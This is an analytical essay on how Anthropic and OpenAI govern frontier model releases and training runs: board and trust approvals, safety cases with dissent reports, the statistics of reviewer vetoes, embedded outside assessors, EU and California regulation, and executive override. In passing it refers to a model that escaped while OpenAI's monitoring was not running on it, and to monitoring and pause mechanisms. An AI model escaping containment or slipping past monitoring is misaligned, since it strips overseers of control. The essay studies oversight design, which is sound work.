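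They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Usually neither has to approve anything, but both must explicitly approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, they might argue that Anthropic's model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous.

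This exception is well chosen because executives in a race can almost always find a rival that is no more careful than they are, so they are the wrong people to judge how much that excuses. Its weakness is that the executives write the argument, so they could avoid the extra approval by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms and mentioning competitors only in passing.

The timing of Risk Reports also limits the board, because they don't come out with each model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve that discussion. The board can presumably still intervene, since it has authority over the chief executive, but it would have to take the initiative.

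Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it, which is an awkward combination. Staff can also report to at least one other executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted Risk Reports with most staff. This may be the more useful protection, because hundreds of people can then notice if the public version leaves out something important.

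OpenAI and Anthropic put different people in charge of similar decisions and don't always reach the same answer. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but each made its own judgement and outsiders had no way to check it.

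### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a much stricter process for training than it has for releases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that OpenAI should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star".

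*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the steps for approving a training run. The training team first writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

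The senior leaders in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Staff should have a plan to pause every affected run if they find a new problem, such as a security flaw, that undermines the safety case.

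If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert before a deadline, the run pauses automatically. A fixed rule is sensible for this part of the process because no one is available to make a judgement.

OpenAI worded all this as what should happen. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them, and that it had announced a pause in training its latest model earlier the same day. OpenAI may well mean to follow a plan it published in the middle of an emergency, but nobody can yet say how the plan works in practice.

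The dissent report is probably the easiest of the guidelines' good ideas to carry out. Senior leaders are busy, and a critic who has spent a week on the argument can show them which parts to examine. But the critic is on the same team as the people whose work they are criticizing. OpenAI could reduce the pressure to soften the criticism by having someone outside that team review the critic's performance.

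### What a veto does

Vetoes catch more problems than majority votes but also stop more sound runs. Suppose three reviewers judge a run independently. Each has an 80% chance of spotting a problem if there is one, and a 10% chance of objecting if the run is sound.

If any one of the three reviewers can veto a run, a bad run goes ahead only if all three miss the problem, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A sound run goes ahead only if none of them objects, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9³). With majority voting, at least two reviewers have to object to stop a run.

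| Rule for stopping a run | Real problems caught | Sound runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three can veto | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must object | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Vetoes are easier to justify when real problems are common. If one run in ten has a problem, then in 1,000 runs vetoes catch about 10 more bad runs than majority voting and stop about 219 more sound ones. Vetoes are then the better rule if missing a problem is at least 23 times as bad as a needless stop. If only one run in a hundred has a problem, missing it would have to be about 250 times as bad.

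For frontier training, both conditions may well hold. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, and a vetoed run can start again once the team has answered the objection, so a needless stop only delays the run by days or weeks.

But letting teams try again also gives a bad run more chances to pass. If a team submits the same bad run five times, and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, the run has about a 4% chance of getting past the vetoes at least once. With majority voting, the chance is 42%. Reviewers should therefore see the earlier objections and ask what has changed.

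All these figures assume that the reviewers make independent errors, which is unlikely because they read the same safety case and dissent report and work for the same company. If all three always missed the same problems and raised the same false alarms, vetoes and majority voting would both do only as well as one reviewer, catching 80% of problems and stopping 10% of sound runs. The Hugging Face incident shows how reviewers could come to share an error. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The chief scientist is one of the people with a veto, and adding more reviewers from the company wouldn't catch a mistake that everyone there shares.

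Reviewers with a veto may also object only when certain, because they know that a single objection will stop an expensive run. If this cut each reviewer's chance of objecting to a real problem from 80% to 50%, three vetoes would catch 87.5% of problems, slightly fewer than majority voting catches at 80%. The research leader has a particular reason not to object, because their own projects depend on the run. If the research leader never objects but the other two still object to 80% of real problems, those two catch 96% between them, so their willingness to object matters most.

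Executives may pick a more agreeable person for a post with a veto than for one that only gives advice. For example, an independent adviser who spots 80% of problems and persuades the chief executive nine times out of ten would stop 72% of all problems, while a compliant officer who has a veto but raises only half of the problems would stop 50%. A company that grants a veto should therefore have the board approve the holder's appointment and any dismissal.

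If OpenAI follows its guidelines for training runs, three senior people will have to agree before a frontier run goes ahead. The guidelines don't cover releases, and one person can still approve a public release unless the board intervenes. It's hard to see why a release should need fewer approvers. A needless delay is more expensive at the release stage, because customers are waiting. But after release, hundreds of millions of people may use the model, and the company can't take back help the model has already given an attacker.

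### Outside assessors

Both companies have recently let outsiders see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

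OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay its report.

These arrangements address the biggest weakness of outside review, which is that reviewers usually get too little access, and get it too late. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to examine Astra. An assessor inside the company can follow a model during training, read internal discussions and learn which tests the company dropped.

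The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, while an embedded assessor can only persuade or publish. So OpenAI's right to ask for delays in publication could matter a great deal. A critical report published a month after a launch can't affect that release decision, though it may improve the next one.

Anthropic's own policy has this problem, because an outside reviewer's comments can arrive after the chief executive has approved the Risk Report. The policy requires an outside review when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust, then has 30 days to comment in public, so the comments may arrive as late as 37 days after the board gets the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before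 the board considers the report, and may make this a requirement.

The policy's standards for choosing a reviewer are better. The organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers with an incentive to be candid, so it rules out teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

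Few people know the subject, so it may be hard to find many who meet such standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out its AI law, illustrates how small the field is. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, and a state office needs people who understand AI, but someone who might soon want a job at a company isn't fully independent of it.

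Outside assessors shouldn't make the release decision, even if they know enough to make it. If a model they approved later causes harm, they have a reason to defend the approval just when the public most needs a frank account of what went wrong. It is also unclear who would hold them accountable for a wrong decision. They are most useful when they give the decision-makers and the public a second opinion that the company can't edit, before the release if possible.

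### Regulators

Under California's law and the European Union's AI Act, AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need a regulator's approval before a release. Both laws leave the decision to the developer and let governments act on what they learn.

California's law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may occur if they wait for better evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach makes good use of companies' knowledge, but it lets each company choose how much risk the public has to accept.

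The European Commission has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

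The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's judgement within the EU, though normally only after the developer has made it. The prospect of being overruled may still influence that judgement, because an executive who expects an inspection has a reason to keep good evidence. OpenAI has also given European officials a body to hold responsible. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks for EU purposes. But that board may have little influence over a launch planned in San Francisco, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the board can stop one.

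*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give the government a larger role. Federal agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

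This follows Jeffrey's division of labour more closely than the companies' own arrangements do. An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is a political question, but insiders are better placed to answer the technical question of what a particular model can do. The difficulty is that the proposal gives agencies six months to publish the levels, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might be critical. A government would therefore have to set levels in terms of risk or capability, which change slowly, and leave the choice of tests to people who can update them every month.

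A regulator that approved each release would be slower still and might be too cautious, because officials get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they delayed. Some extra caution is welcome for catastrophic risks, but delaying a model can also do harm if it would help defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them. The regulator would also need staff who understand the evidence, and governments are competing for those people with the companies they oversee.

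### The power to override

Executives currently make the final judgement on most releases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has called for an end to leadership's power to override internal safety decisions. The argument is that a chief executive has more to gain from a launch than anyone else in the company, and that a safety group the chief executive can ignore offers protection only when the chief executive already agrees with it.

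There is a reasonable case for leaving the final judgement with executives. If a release goes wrong, courts and regulators can hold a named person to account, whereas members of a committee can each blame the others. Executives are also the only people who can provide the staff and computing power to fix the problems the tests found. And they have to consider the benefits of a release. A safety group that answers only for accidents has little reason to approve anything uncertain, including a model that would help hospitals defend against hackers.

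The decision-maker also needs to be able to act quickly, because nobody should have to wait for a committee meeting before withdrawing a misbehaving model. OpenAI's rule against filibusters lets leadership act without the advisory group, and sometimes that will be the more cautious option.

But most of this case supports making executives responsible, not letting them release a model against advice on their own. The chief executive could act alone to delay, restrict or withdraw any model, but would need approval from the board's safety committee to release one that the internal safety group had advised against. Anthropic already requires something similar when its argument depends on competitors. Such disagreements should be rare, so even part-time directors could give each one proper attention.

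This works only if the executives don't control what the directors hear. Suppose the safety group advises against releasing version A because its monitoring score is 43, and the chief executive wants to release it because it does very well on everything else. The directors should hear the group's reasons directly from the group, along with the outside assessors' view, before the chief executive's case. They should also have the power to appoint and remove the group's members. Otherwise the chief executive could avoid the vote by choosing a safety group that never objects.
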